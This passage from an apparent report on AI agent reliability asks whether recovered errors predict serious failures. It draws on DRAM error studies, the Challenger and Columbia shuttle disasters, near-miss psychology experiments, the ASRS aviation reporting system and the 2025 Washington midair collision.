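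Schroeder, Pinheiro and Weber (2009), in *DRAM Errors in the Wild*, recorded both kinds across most of Google's servers, tens of thousands of machines, from January 2006 to June 2008. Over a year, about 8% of memory modules had at least one correctable error and 0.22% had an uncorrectable one. The researchers then asked how much more likely an uncorrectable error was in a module that had already needed correction. Three of the hardware designs, which they call platforms, had enough data for this:

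| | Platform A | Platform C | Platform D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modules with a correctable error in a year | 21.2% | 3.7% | 2.8% |
| Modules with an uncorrectable error in a year | 0.05% | 0.28% | 0.25% |
| Rise in the chance of an uncorrectable error in a month with correctable errors | 27 times | 193 times | 431 times |
| Rise in the month after one with correctable errors | 9 times | 19 times | 47 times |

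The last row is the fairest measure of prediction because the correctable error definitely came first. Even there, a module on platform D was 47 times as likely to fail in the month after a correctable error as in the month after none. Modules with more correctable errors in a month were also more likely to have an uncorrectable one.

These recoveries work as a warning because the defect behind the error usually remains. Schroeder and colleagues found strong evidence that most memory errors come from permanent physical defects rather than random events such as cosmic rays. A defective module keeps producing errors until somebody replaces it. In more than 85% of cases, a correctable error was followed by another in the same module within the month. An uncorrectable error is physically the same kind of event as a correctable one, but with more bits wrong.

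But the warning is mostly a false alarm. On platforms C and D, only about 2% of modules with correctable errors had an uncorrectable one in the same month, so replacing every module with a correctable error would mean discarding about fifty to prevent one crash that month. A statistical model that also included the module's capacity and the errors in neighbouring modules did not predict uncorrectable errors significantly better. The researchers concluded that early replacement makes sense only where downtime is very expensive.

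The first two rows of the table show a second reason for caution when comparing agents. Platform A had by far the most modules with correctable errors and the fewest with uncorrectable ones. Corrections predicted failure within each platform, but a buyer who used them to compare platforms would have picked the wrong one. Schroeder and colleagues suspect that the error-correcting codes explain the difference, because Platforms C and D lacked a stronger code that can repair several wrong bits at once. In the probability model's terms, C and D had a lower error rate but a much higher escape share.

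Engineers also can't assume that the result holds for other kinds of storage. In solid-state drives, the rate of bit errors before correction does not predict uncorrectable errors, although the two seem as closely related as they do in memory.

### Looking back from a failure

Near misses often precede disasters, but that doesn't mean they predict them. In the memory data, 65% to 80% of uncorrectable errors followed a correctable one in the same month, but on platforms C and D, a correctable error was followed by an uncorrectable one only about one time in fifty. Someone who investigated only the uncorrectable errors would usually find a correctable one beforehand, and might overestimate how well correctable errors predict them.

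Medical writers often look back in this way. In *Near Misses as Signals of System Vulnerability in Thoracic Surgery*, Magouliotis, Androutsopoulou and colleagues (2026) write that near misses frequently precede major complications after chest surgery. That may well be true, but their review gathers themes from 41 sources and does not measure how often a complication follows a near miss. They acknowledge that estimates of near-miss frequency are limited because hospitals have no standard way of reporting them.

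The review reports that differences between hospitals in death rates after lung surgery come more from how well staff rescue patients with complications than from how many complications occur. As with the memory platforms, a hospital's complication count would be a poor guide to its death rate unless one also knew how good it was at rescue.

### How to test this for agents

An agent's recovered error might make failure more likely later in the same run. A separate prediction to test is that an agent that has recovered from errors on one set of tasks is more likely to fail on similar tasks afterwards.

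Within a run, a recovered error could make a serious failure more or less likely. The repair may leave damage behind, as in the migration, where restoring last night's snapshot could have erased the morning's new records. The agent may also keep relying on a mistaken idea that caused the error. But the error may instead make the agent more careful. After its bad delete command, the migrating agent named the copy in every command.

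Task difficulty is the main thing that could mislead a researcher here, because hard tasks produce more errors of every kind. As an invented example, suppose an agent does 500 easy runs and 500 hard ones. It recovers from an error in 10% of the easy runs and 60% of the hard ones. It fails 2% of the easy runs and 20% of the hard ones, whether or not it recovered from an error. Across all the runs, 17% of those with a recovered error fail, against 8% of those without. The rate is about twice as high only because more of the runs with recovered errors were hard. The recoveries could still help a manager who didn't know which tasks were hard. But the correlation would not mean that preventing the small errors would prevent the failures, which is the mistake many of Heinrich's readers made about accidents.

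A good study would therefore run the same version of an agent many times on each task and compare runs of the same task. A trace checker or a human reader would mark the errors in each trajectory, what caused them and what stopped them, without knowing how the run ended. Otherwise the reader would search the failed runs more thoroughly, as the railway did with its fatal accidents. To test prediction across tasks, the researcher would count recovered errors in one batch of runs and failures in a later batch, then report how many failures had a warning and how many warnings were not followed by a failure.

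She could also replay the error, which no railway can do, by restarting the agent from the moment just before a barrier caught it, in a sealed copy of the system with that barrier switched off. If the deletion goes through and the agent never notices, the recovered error was one barrier away from a failure. But if the agent counts the rows and restores the deleted ones, the error was at least two barriers away.

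### When a recovered error is a warning

A recovered error is most informative when a serious failure could happen in the same way, with only the barrier or the luck different. In the migration, for example, the wrong connection setting could send the next delete command down the same path on a night when the backup had failed. The airline's agent that cancels a booking without looking up the date did not recover from anything, but its mechanism is also shared with a failure, because it will do the wrong thing the first time a customer lies about when he booked. A hundred mistyped file names are very weak evidence about whether an agent will misread a refund policy, just as twisted ankles are weak evidence about chemical leaks.

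For recovered errors to predict a serious failure, the system also has to stay the same between the two. A faulty memory module stays faulty, but companies often change their agents by moving to a new model, rewriting the instructions or granting new permissions. Any of these changes may remove an old weakness or add a new one, and the old count of recoveries then describes only the earlier version. Similarly, once an engineer corrects the connection setting, the errors it caused no longer predict failures.

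Finally, the errors have to be found in the same way throughout. On some of Google's platforms, the hardware scanned the memory for errors whenever it was idle, while on others an error was found only when software read the affected spot. Schroeder and colleagues point out that on the second kind, busier machines may have seemed to have more errors only because they read their memory more often. Likewise, if a company tells its agent to mention every recovery, or installs a better trace checker, its count of recovered errors may double with no change in the risk.

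When all of this holds, a rise in one kind of recovered error is a good reason to look for the cause. A fall in recovered errors, or a record with none, is weaker evidence of safety. Between 20% and 35% of the uncorrectable memory errors had no correctable error before them in the same month, even though the hardware detected and logged errors automatically, without relying on anyone to report them.

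## Why do repeated recoveries make people less careful?

When people see the same fault end harmlessly many times, they often come to consider it normal and then take more risks with it. The best-known case is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decision to launch for her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and introduced the term "normalization of deviance" for how a group comes to accept a warning sign as normal because nothing bad has followed it.

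### The seals on Challenger's boosters

The shuttle took off with the help of two solid-fuel rocket boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built in segments. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint between segments to keep hot gas from escaping. If the joints had worked as designed, hot gas would not have damaged the rings at all.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the history of the seals in its report. These were some of the main events:

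| Launch | What engineers found afterwards | What NASA and Thiokol did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a primary ring about 0.28 inches thick | Continued flying |
| February 1984 | Erosion of primary rings in two joints | Calculated how deep erosion could go, showed in the laboratory that a ring with a slightly deeper cut would still seal, and accepted some erosion |
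| January 1985 | After the coldest launch so far, soot showed that gas had got past primary rings | Judged the condition acceptable for the next flight |
| April 1985 | In a joint at the nozzle, the primary ring had failed to seal and gas had eroded the backup | Imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for each later flight |

Vaughan found that engineers kept repeating the same sequence. They found damage, acknowledged that the risk had risen, analysed the damage, and judged the risk acceptable. The shuttle then flew and came back. Damage that recurred within the limits they had calculated seemed to confirm their analysis. Any erosion surprised engineers in 1981, but by 1985 they expected it and were relying on the backup ring to hold if the primary one failed.

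The night before Challenger's last launch, forecasters predicted unusual cold, which makes rubber stiffer and slower to seal. Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the rings on the coldest earlier flight. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Thiokol's managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the temperature at liftoff was 36°F.

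The earlier damage could have supported the engineers' case. The Commission later found signs of heat damage on only four of the 21 launches at 61°F or warmer, but on every colder launch. The engineers had not presented the comparison that way. They had mainly shown flights with damage, and the link with cold looked weak because one of those flights had been on a warm day. To see the warning in the seven harmless incidents, someone had to compare them with the flights without damage.

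### Did NASA knowingly gamble?

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette. Each time the shuttle flew with eroded seals and returned, people took that as a reason to worry less about the next flight.

Vaughan had expected to find misconduct. She told Columbia Magazine that the disaster had looked like a typical case, with production pressures and broken rules. In Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, she describes spending a year with about 5,000 pages of hearing transcripts and realising halfway through that she "had made a tremendous mistake". The actions she had mistaken for violations complied with NASA's rules. A waiver, for example, was a formal procedure with its own paperwork and review, though some outsiders thought it meant NASA had ignored a requirement. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes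 her conclusion that "No one was playing 'Russian roulette'".

Vaughan's account also differs from groupthink, in which members of a close group suppress their doubts. Groupthink was the dominant theory until her book came out, according to Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster*. In her account, engineers could voice doubts, analyse them and record the result, and still loosen the standard a little more each time.

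Stricter enforcement might have saved Challenger if the engineers had been breaking rules, but it would have changed little if each review followed the rules and started from the previous review's conclusion.

The Presidential Commission judged NASA more harshly than Vaughan did. It found that NASA did not accept its own engineers' judgement that the joint design was unacceptable, and minimised the growing problems in management briefings. Vaughan's account explains the years of reviews more convincingly than it explains the night before the launch, when managers overruled engineers who wanted to wait.

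### Foam strikes before Columbia

Seventeen years later, NASA lost a second shuttle after a similar history. In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. On the way home two weeks later, hot gas entered the damaged wing and the shuttle broke apart, killing its crew of seven.

According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's 2003 report, the shuttle's design requirements did not allow debris from the tank to hit the spacecraft. But foam had come off on 65 of the 79 flights for which the Board had usable pictures. Because the shuttle always landed safely, NASA came to treat foam damage mainly as a maintenance job between flights. The piece that hit Columbia came from a ramp of foam that had shed material on at least six earlier flights, including one in October 2002, when the foam struck a booster. NASA let the shuttle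 fly again before engineers had finished studying that strike.

Six harmless losses are very weak evidence of safety. Even if each loss had a 39% chance of destroying a shuttle, all six would be harmless about 5% of the time.

### A manager saved by luck

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) used experiments to test whether harmless outcomes cause people to take more risk. Case studies can't show this, because researchers choose the cases after a disaster. Dillon and Tinsley proposed that people count near misses as successes and so feel safer.

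In the first experiment, students, NASA staff and contractors judged a fictional manager of an uncrewed spacecraft. Under time pressure, he had skipped a review and left a possible design flaw uninvestigated. Some participants read that the mission went well. Others read that the flaw caused a problem after launch, but the spacecraft survived because of a chance alignment with the sun. A third group read that the spacecraft was lost. The manager's decisions were the same in all three versions. Participants rated the manager whose spacecraft survived by luck about as highly as the one whose mission had no problems.

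This is a form of outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result instead of by what the person knew when making it. PsyPost's *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* describes a similar experiment in which 142 pilots judged fictional colleagues who took off in doubtful weather. The stories began the same way but ended in a safe landing, a close call or a crash. The researchers warned that pilots might be drawing the wrong lessons from close calls.

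In Dillon and Tinsley's second experiment, participants operated a simulated Mars rover and decided each day whether to drive it. A severe sandstorm was likely, with a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels. According to a supplement to the paper, the two groups of participants saw the same failure data, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. In a 2011 article for *Harvard Business Review*, Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen reported that about three quarters of that group drove on, compared with 13% of the other. Both groups said they knew the risk was 40%.

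That is a large difference for one paragraph to make, but the bolder drivers may have been partly rational. If a rover has come through several storms, the 40% estimate might be too high. These drivers said they still believed the risk was 40%, which counts against this explanation, though they may have repeated the official figure without fully trusting it. The study best supports the claim that people can report one risk and act on a different feeling about it.

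### "We coped" and "we almost failed"

Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin then studied decisions about natural hazards. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* describes two studies they published in 2011. Participants decided how much flood insurance to buy in one study and whether to evacuate before a hurricane in the other. Those with a past near miss bought less insurance, or none, and were less willing to evacuate. This was true of both the general public and people who worked on risk and natural disasters.

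In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012), the same researchers asked why a near miss sometimes makes people more careful instead. People who see it as a disaster that did not happen (a "resilient" near miss) conclude that they can cope, while people who see it as a disaster that almost happened (a "vulnerable" near miss) conclude that they were exposed. A homeowner who remembers that the last hurricane left her house intact may stay for the next one, but she has more reason to leave if she remembers that it dropped a tree where she usually parks.

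*Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015), a later paper by the same two lead researchers, compared three groups facing a hurricane. One read about a near miss with no bad consequences, another read about a near miss with striking signs of harm, and the third received no near-miss information. The first group was less likely to take protective measures than the other two. Participants' general willingness to take risks was the same in all three groups, but their optimism differed, and this difference helped explain their choices. In *Close encounters*, her summary of this research, Dillon argues that near misses mainly change how people imagine the consequences of a hazard, rather than how likely they think the hazard is.

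These results repeat the effect with different hazards, but they come from one group of researchers and mostly from choices about imaginary storms. AIHA's *Interpreting near misses*, an article for workplace safety professionals, calls research on near misses "unequivocal" and says people are much more likely to find them reassuring than alarming. Evidence from real storms is more mixed:

- **Worry after Hurricane Dorian.** de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues (2024), in *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian*, surveyed 871 residents of flood-prone parts of Florida as the storm approached in 2019. It missed Florida, and 255 of the same households answered again some months later. They were less worried about flooding than before. But worry normally falls once a storm has gone, so this doesn't show that they would prepare less for the next one.
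- **Evacuation in South Carolina.** Dillon cites research from 1998 on two hurricanes in 1996. Many people had left South Carolina before the first, Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. The wasted trip played only a minor role in their decisions about the second, Fran.
- **House prices.** Bakkensen, Ding and Ma cite a study of a county that had a near miss. Homes in its flood zones lost 19% of their value relative to other homes in the county, which suggests that buyers had become more cautious.

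The effect also has a narrower scope than the phrase "near miss" suggests. Tinsley and colleagues studied only good outcomes that depended on chance, and explicitly excluded crises averted by a last-minute effort. Their results therefore apply most directly to latent failures such as the airline agent's unchecked cancellation. An agent that notices and repairs its own mistake might reassure a manager even more, because the repair looks like skill. These experiments did not test that, and their participants were not supervisors of AI agents.

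### Which near misses airlines learned from

*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) looked for the same pattern in the records of American airlines from 1990 to 2007. It used a statistical method that compares each airline with itself over time to test whether safety improved after accidents and near misses.

Airlines improved after their own accidents and those of other airlines. They also improved after near misses in which the danger was obvious, such as fire on board or ice on the wings, but not after those without clear signs of danger, such as an aircraft rolling on the runway when it should be stopped (Claims Journal, *Airlines Aren’t Learning Enough From Near Misses*, 2016).

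This evidence is useful because it concerns real organisations, but the airlines may have had a good reason to concentrate on fire and ice. Those events had caused accidents before, so there was more to gain from preventing them. We would also need to know how dangerous the other events were to show that airlines were wrong to neglect them. Madsen himself told The Daily Universe (*BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety*, 2016) that airlines pay more attention to near misses than any other industry does.

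According to Claims Journal, he advised looking at events that the industry once considered unacceptable but that now happen often. A company could do the same with its agents. If deleting a live table would have stopped work in the first month, the company should ask why the fifth deletion, in the sixth month, didn't.

Leaders can also affect what an organisation counts as a near miss. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes Madsen's research on NASA data from 1989 to 2010. When leaders emphasised safety and the importance of a project, NASA was more likely to recognise near misses instead of passing them off as successes. Madsen said leaders had to back up their words, because employees notice what managers really value.

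### When a safe record is good evidence

Becoming less worried after many safe outcomes can be reasonable. Agent B's 60 recoveries were evidence that its barriers worked, and NASA's engineers had laboratory tests and calculations as well as safe flights.

But B's recoveries also showed that it erred often, and someone who overlooks the errors will feel safer after each near miss.

Before Challenger's last flight, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss, and seven of those flights had heat damage in the kind of joint that later failed. With the uniform prior used earlier for agents A and B, the estimated chance of damage on a flight is 8/26, or 31%, and the estimated chance that damage destroys the shuttle is 1/9, or 11%. Multiplying these gives an estimated 3.4% chance of losing the shuttle to such damage on the next flight. For 24 flights with no damage at all, the same method gives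 1.9%. The figures depend heavily on the prior, but people had no reason to feel safer after seven near misses than they would have after a clean record.

Twenty-four flights were also far too few to support great confidence. By the rule of three, they could rule out only failure rates above about 12%. Feynman reported that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000, while working engineers put it closer to one in 100.

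A safe record also covers only the conditions that have already occurred. No shuttle had launched with seals as cold as Challenger's, so the earlier flights provided little evidence about how its seals would perform.

### The same event can reassure or warn

The manager in the migration example could read either of these sentences about the deleted table:

- "The agent detected an accidental deletion and restored the table from backup."
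- "The agent deleted the live customer table, and the company would have lost it if last night's backup had failed."

Both are accurate. But the hurricane studies suggest that a manager is more likely to restrict the agent's permissions after reading the second than after reading the first. So a report can mention every recovered error and still make its reader less careful.

People also differ in how strongly they tend to see near misses as signs of vulnerability or of resilience. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* presents a questionnaire, developed with 298 online respondents, that measures this tendency. Two managers could read the same description of a near miss and disagree about whether anything needs fixing.

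A company could test the effect on its own reviewers by showing them the same run with one of the two sentences, chosen at random, and asking whether they would let the agent work without human approval next time. The test should also include some runs with trivial errors, because a good wording would make reviewers more careful about the deletion without making them equally alarmed by a mistyped file name.

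## How does aviation learn of errors that only the crew saw?

Pilots sometimes make an error and correct it without anyone on the ground noticing. Suppose a crew misunderstands a clearance and starts to descend towards the wrong altitude, and the first officer catches the mistake fifty feet later. The flight lands on time, and only the two pilots know what happened. An airline can learn of such errors by asking crews to report them, searching the aircraft's recorded data, or having an observer sit in the cockpit. The main US system for collecting crew reports began after a 1974 crash involving a kind of clearance that had already confused pilots at another airline.

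### TWA flight 514

On 1 December 1974, a TWA Boeing 727 bound for Washington National Airport diverted to Dulles because of storm crosswinds. A controller cleared it for the approach, and the crew discussed how low the clearance allowed them to go. The aircraft hit a ridge about 25 nautical miles west of Dulles, killing all 92 people on board. This account comes from *Safety through confidentiality*, an interview by the pilots' association AOPA with Linda Connell, who directed the American reporting system until 2018. Controllers may now tell a crew to maintain a stated altitude before adding "cleared for the approach". Connell credits later reports with helping to show why pilots needed this clearer wording.

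An incident at United Airlines in October foreshadowed the crash, and the language of approach clearances had confused some of United's crews too. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, United shared the incident only within the company, but Connell told AOPA that United had informed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which "didn't know what to do with the information".

The two versions point to different faults. If United kept the warning to itself, airlines needed a way to share reports of such events. If the FAA had the warning, collecting reports better would not have been enough, because someone also had to act on them.

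### Why the reports go to NASA

The FAA launched its own reporting programme in the spring of 1975 and, by Connell's account, had received no reports after six months. The FAA writes aviation rules and punishes pilots who break them, so a pilot who reported an error might be giving it evidence against himself.

Pilots also had older grievances against the FAA. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) describes a study of near collisions that the FAA ran in the 1960s and early 1970s with help from people in aviation. These participants came to believe that the FAA had not shared the data with them and had manipulated or omitted some of it. When the 1975 programme began, most aviation organisations opposed it. The Air Line Pilots Association, the pilots' union, told the FAA that the agency could not be the one to receive the reports.

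NASA could take that role because it had no power to punish pilots or controllers. Researchers at its Ames Research Center in California also studied human error in aviation and had begun work on an anonymous reporting scheme. The FAA agreed to pay for the new system and NASA agreed to run it. Aviation organisations promised to recommend it to their members after the FAA made changes, including deleting airline names and aircraft models from the data. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began operations on 15 April 1976, according to NASA.

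About 400 reports a month came in at first. NASA's role probably explains much of the change, but the FAA had also promised reporters strong protection from penalties, and the organisations that had opposed the first programme now supported the second. The early numbers can't show how much each contributed.

### What a reporter gets in return

NASA removes the reporter's identity, and a federal regulation bars the FAA from using the report in any enforcement action, except for information about accidents or crimes. These protections are enough for a pilot whose error nobody else saw, but they do little for one who climbed through his assigned altitude while a controller watched on radar, because the FAA can build a case from the radar data. The FAA therefore also waives the penalty for some violations if the pilot has reported them.

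Under the original waiver, if anyone filed a timely report about an incident, everybody involved escaped punishment. In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish it. He said it had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, when the FAA completed 324. He also said that at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation.

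The system's defenders replied that only about 3% of reports dealt with enforcement matters. That doesn't contradict Bond's figures, since a small share of the reports could still cover about a quarter of the FAA's cases. But Congressman John Burton found that about 28% of the blocked cases failed because the FAA did not ask NASA in time whether a report existed, a problem that better administration could have fixed.

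The two sides compromised. The waiver now covers only the person who files, and that person has to prove it. This gives the captain and the first officer separate reasons to report, so analysts may receive two accounts of the same event. Under the current terms, which NASA's briefing quotes from an FAA circular, the FAA imposes neither a fine nor a suspension if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
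- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal that the person lacked the necessary qualifications or competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The person can prove that he or she sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when he or she learned of it or should have done.

The FAA can still record that a violation occurred. Under the third condition, that finding could disqualify the pilot from the waiver if he makes another mistake within five years.

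The ten-day limit encourages pilots to report before they know whether they are in trouble. *Aviation Safety Incident Reporting*, an earlier paper by Connell, repeats the usual advice, "When in doubt, fill it out." Pilots also have motives other than fear of punishment. Connell told AOPA that about 42% of reports have nothing to do with broken rules. An AI agent has no licence to lose, so a comparable incentive would have to come from the rewards used in training.

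### From a report to a warning

Pilots, air traffic controllers, dispatchers, cabin crew, mechanics and drone operators can file reports online or by post. The form has questions on topics such as the weather, the aircraft and the reporter's experience, and space for a description in the reporter's own words. Connell values the description most because it can explain how people detected and resolved a problem. Investigators often can't learn this after a fatal accident because the crew are dead.

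NASA does not process reports of accidents or crimes. According to the FAA's *Business Rules*, it sends accident reports to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and reports of crimes to the FAA and the Department of Justice. Eisenbraun notes that in the early system, only these reports left NASA with the reporter's name attached.

Two analysts read each remaining report within five working days, looking first for urgent hazards. The staff include experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. They group reports of the same event and choose some for detailed analysis. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clarify a point. In 1979, about 16% of reports needed a call, and analysts reached roughly 70% of those reporters.

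Any call to the reporter has to come before NASA removes the reporter's identity. The top strip of the form carries the reporter's name and address, and NASA returns it as proof of filing. NASA then deletes the identifying details and destroys the original. Many published records also replace the airport's name with "ZZZ". Removing these details prevents anyone from tracing the reporter, but it also rules out follow-up questions.

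If a report describes a continuing hazard, NASA can send an alert to whoever has the authority to fix it. It sent 7,436 alerts between April 1976 and December 2023. In one case from 2023, a chart for pilots and a chart for controllers showed different directions for a holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait. After the alert, an FAA office said it would have the charts corrected. In another case, the mirrors of a solar power plant in the California desert were dazzling pilots. The FAA had approved the plant, but its operators repositioned the mirrors after reports and an alert.

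NASA can't order anyone to make such changes. According to its *ASRS Database Online*, it also doesn't verify reports, and leaves investigation to the proper authorities. This works better for a report about a chart, which is easy to check, than for a report about what a controller said.

### How many reports get a full analysis?

NASA received 94,302 reports in 2017 and 106,087 in 2023. The cumulative total had passed 2 million by the end of 2023, and NASA now puts it at over 2.3 million. AIN (2025), an aviation news service, reports an average of 11,000 a month for 2025, which would be about 130,000 over a full year.

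Analysts read and roughly categorise every report, but they fully analyse only a minority and add those to the public database. The FAA puts that share at less than 20%, InvestigateWest puts it at 20% in an undated article, and AOPA put it at about 7% around 2018.

The share of reports that reach the database has probably fallen as the system has grown. NASA received 34,348 reports in 1998, and the database gained 8,402 incidents from that year, or about one for every four reports. By 2023 the number of reports had tripled. Connell told AOPA in 2018 that the system's funding had been flat since 1997.

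An event appears in the public database only if a reporter chose to describe it and analysts then chose to publish the description. The analysts' choice favours reports that experts find instructive, which makes the database more useful for learning about hazards and less useful for counting them.

### Recorders and observers

Airlines also learn about errors from the aircraft. In flight-data monitoring, software searches the data recorded on an airline's ordinary flights for signs of trouble, such as an approach flown too fast. The crew doesn't have to notice the problem or be willing to report it. Airlines share much of this information through ASIAS, an FAA-supported programme that has data from more than 32 million flights, according to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

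Recorded data have gaps too. Many airliners carry a system that warns of nearby aircraft, first by calling out "Traffic, traffic". If the danger grows, it may tell the pilots to climb or descend. ASIAS told the NTSB that nearly all flights record the instruction to climb or descend, but only about 42% record the first warning. The data also can't show why a crew did something. They may show that an aircraft descended early, but not that two pilots understood a clearance differently.

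A trace checker does similar work for an AI agent, but it has more evidence than speeds and altitudes because it can also read the agent's messages.

In a line operations safety audit, a trained observer rides in the cockpit on ordinary flights and records threats, errors, and how the crew deals with them. Observers can see things that both flight recorders and people filing reports miss. They use a scheme called Threat and Error Management, in which a threat is a difficulty from outside the crew, such as bad weather or crowded airspace. If the crew mishandles a threat or one of its own errors, the result may be an undesired state, in which the margin of safety has shrunk.

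Observers in the cockpit can count errors that the crew never noticed. Suppose observers record 200 errors, of which the crews notice 120 and correct 110. Even if every crew reported everything it knew, a voluntary system would collect reports of only 120 errors. The other 80 would be missing, along with any evidence that unnoticed errors were so common. But an airline can observe only a small number of its flights, and pilots may fly more carefully when an observer is sitting behind them.

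Threat and Error Management later spread to air traffic controller training, though perhaps not very far. The FAA told the NTSB that by the end of 2017 all its controllers had completed training that included it. After the 2025 collision in Washington, investigators interviewed controllers at the airport's tower, and none knew the term or the ideas behind it.

### Why reports can't give a rate

The share of errors that people report varies between groups and over time. According to Connell's paper, incidents reported by cabin crew in the ASRS database rose from 61 in 1997 to 388 in 1998, just after NASA introduced a form designed for them. Much of this sixfold rise surely came from more reporting rather than more danger in cabins.

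Controllers filed less often than pilots. Connell explains that they face different disciplinary rules and so have less to gain from the waiver. The difference in counts therefore doesn't show that controllers make far fewer mistakes.

A fall in reports is just as hard to interpret. In 2025, the figures from the reporting programme of ACSF, a charter safety body, fell. According to AIN, ACSF suggested that the cause might be the season, better training or safer flying, but also warned that employees might simply have been filing fewer reports.

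Reports are better evidence of what can happen, and how, than of how often it happens. One credible account of two charts that disagree is enough to justify correcting them. An analyst who wants to know whether near collisions are becoming more common needs a source, such as radar, that does not depend on anyone deciding to report.

### The Washington collision

On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River beside Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The jet was about to land on runway 33, and the helicopter was following a published route that passed close to the runway's approach path. The helicopter's crew had told the controller that they could see the jet, but they had not positively identified it, and they were flying above the route's maximum altitude. The jet's pilots heard a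 "Traffic, traffic" alert about 20 seconds before the collision. The jet's collision-avoidance system didn't tell them to climb or descend because it suppressed such instructions below 900 feet during a descent.

The NTSB then looked for earlier signs of danger. These are some of the encounters between aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport that appeared in the records, with yearly averages:

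| Source | Period | Events | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots' voluntary reports through their airlines | Feb 2020 to Oct 2024 | 85 | 18 |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | Jan 2011 to Aug 2023 | 26 | 2 |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | Mar 2013 to Mar 2024 | 90 | 8 |
| NASA's public database | 1988 to 2024 | 33 | 1 |
| Automatic instructions to airliners to climb or descend | 2021 to 2024 | 78 | 20 |
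| Radar: less than 1 nautical mile apart horizontally and 400 feet vertically | Oct 2021 to Dec 2024 | 15,214 | 4,700 |
| Radar: less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically | Oct 2021 to Dec 2024 | 85 | 26 |

The largest number includes encounters that may not have been dangerous. Two aircraft almost a mile apart may be perfectly safe if the pilots can see each other, and the radar data do not show whether they could. The 85 closest encounters are a better measure of danger. (Pilots also filed 85 reports through their airlines, but the match is a coincidence.) The rows cannot be added together, since one event may appear in several of them. The 33 records in NASA's database are probably fewer than the reports people filed, because most reports never get into it.

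In one of those records, from April 2024, an airline pilot told ASRS that his cockpit system had warned of a helicopter about 300 feet below during an approach to another of the airport's runways. He never saw the helicopter, and no controller had mentioned it. The crew landed normally, and he suggested better separation between landing aircraft and helicopters on the river.

The Army's near-miss system, by contrast, contained only 24 events from October 2019 to February 2025, none of them near the airport. Yet 13 months of radar data showed that 260 of 523 helicopter flights went above the altitude limit at least once on the stretch of route where the collision happened. Some of the pilots may not have known they were too high. The NTSB found that the Army had not properly informed its pilots how far their altimeters could be wrong, and pilots can't report an error that their instruments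 don't show. Flight-data monitoring might have revealed the pattern, but the Army had no such programme for these helicopters. An Army official testified that the Defense Department required one but had not funded it.

Even a proper rate could mislead. Over the five years before March 2025, flights near the airport received 13.9 instructions to climb or descend per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationally, and the airport ranked 114th out of 257. But the system suppresses these instructions close to the ground, so the rate left out the part of the approach where the collision happened.

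Much of the evidence was available before the crash, but people were not using it to look for this danger. The FAA had radar data that could show close encounters and helicopters flying too high, but had not tracked either. FAA officials admitted at the NTSB's hearing that they had missed the signs. "The data was in their own systems," NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said, according to KIOS's *NTSB blames 'deep' systemic failures for deadly midair collision near Washington, D.C* (2026). The jet's operator, PSA Airlines, had no access to the radar data and didn't identify a raised risk of collision. The Army did not take part in ASIAS.

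People had identified this hazard before the disaster, although such signs are easier to pick out afterward. A near miss between an airliner and a military helicopter in May 2013 led to a working group at the airport's tower. The group recommended moving or removing the helicopter route, and the FAA did neither, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*. Homendy told reporters that the route left at most 75 feet between a helicopter and a landing aircraft, which anyone could have worked out from the charts without any reports.

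Some people at the tower had also learned not to report. One FAA employee who had worked there told investigators that managers often discouraged reporting because it made the facility "look bad", and that she suffered retaliation for raising safety problems. Although ASRS can protect a reporter's name, it can't make an organisation welcome reports.

The FAA removed that section of the route from its charts in March 2025. According to FedScoop's *FAA, DOD data silos were partly to blame for last year’s DCA*, Homendy told a Senate hearing that the agency had still not adopted a simple definition of a close call by February 2026. Until it does, one analyst could count 15,214 close calls and another 85 in the same 39 months of radar data.

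## Why do hospitals hear of so few of the errors their staff fix?

Nurses and doctors often correct errors that nobody else has noticed. Most hospitals have a system for reporting these errors, but staff report few of them. Hewitt and Chreim interviewed practitioners at an Ontario hospital and found that most usually fixed a problem and then forgot about it. Under the hospital's written rule, staff were supposed to file a report whenever medical care had harmed a patient or could have done so.

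### Fix and forget

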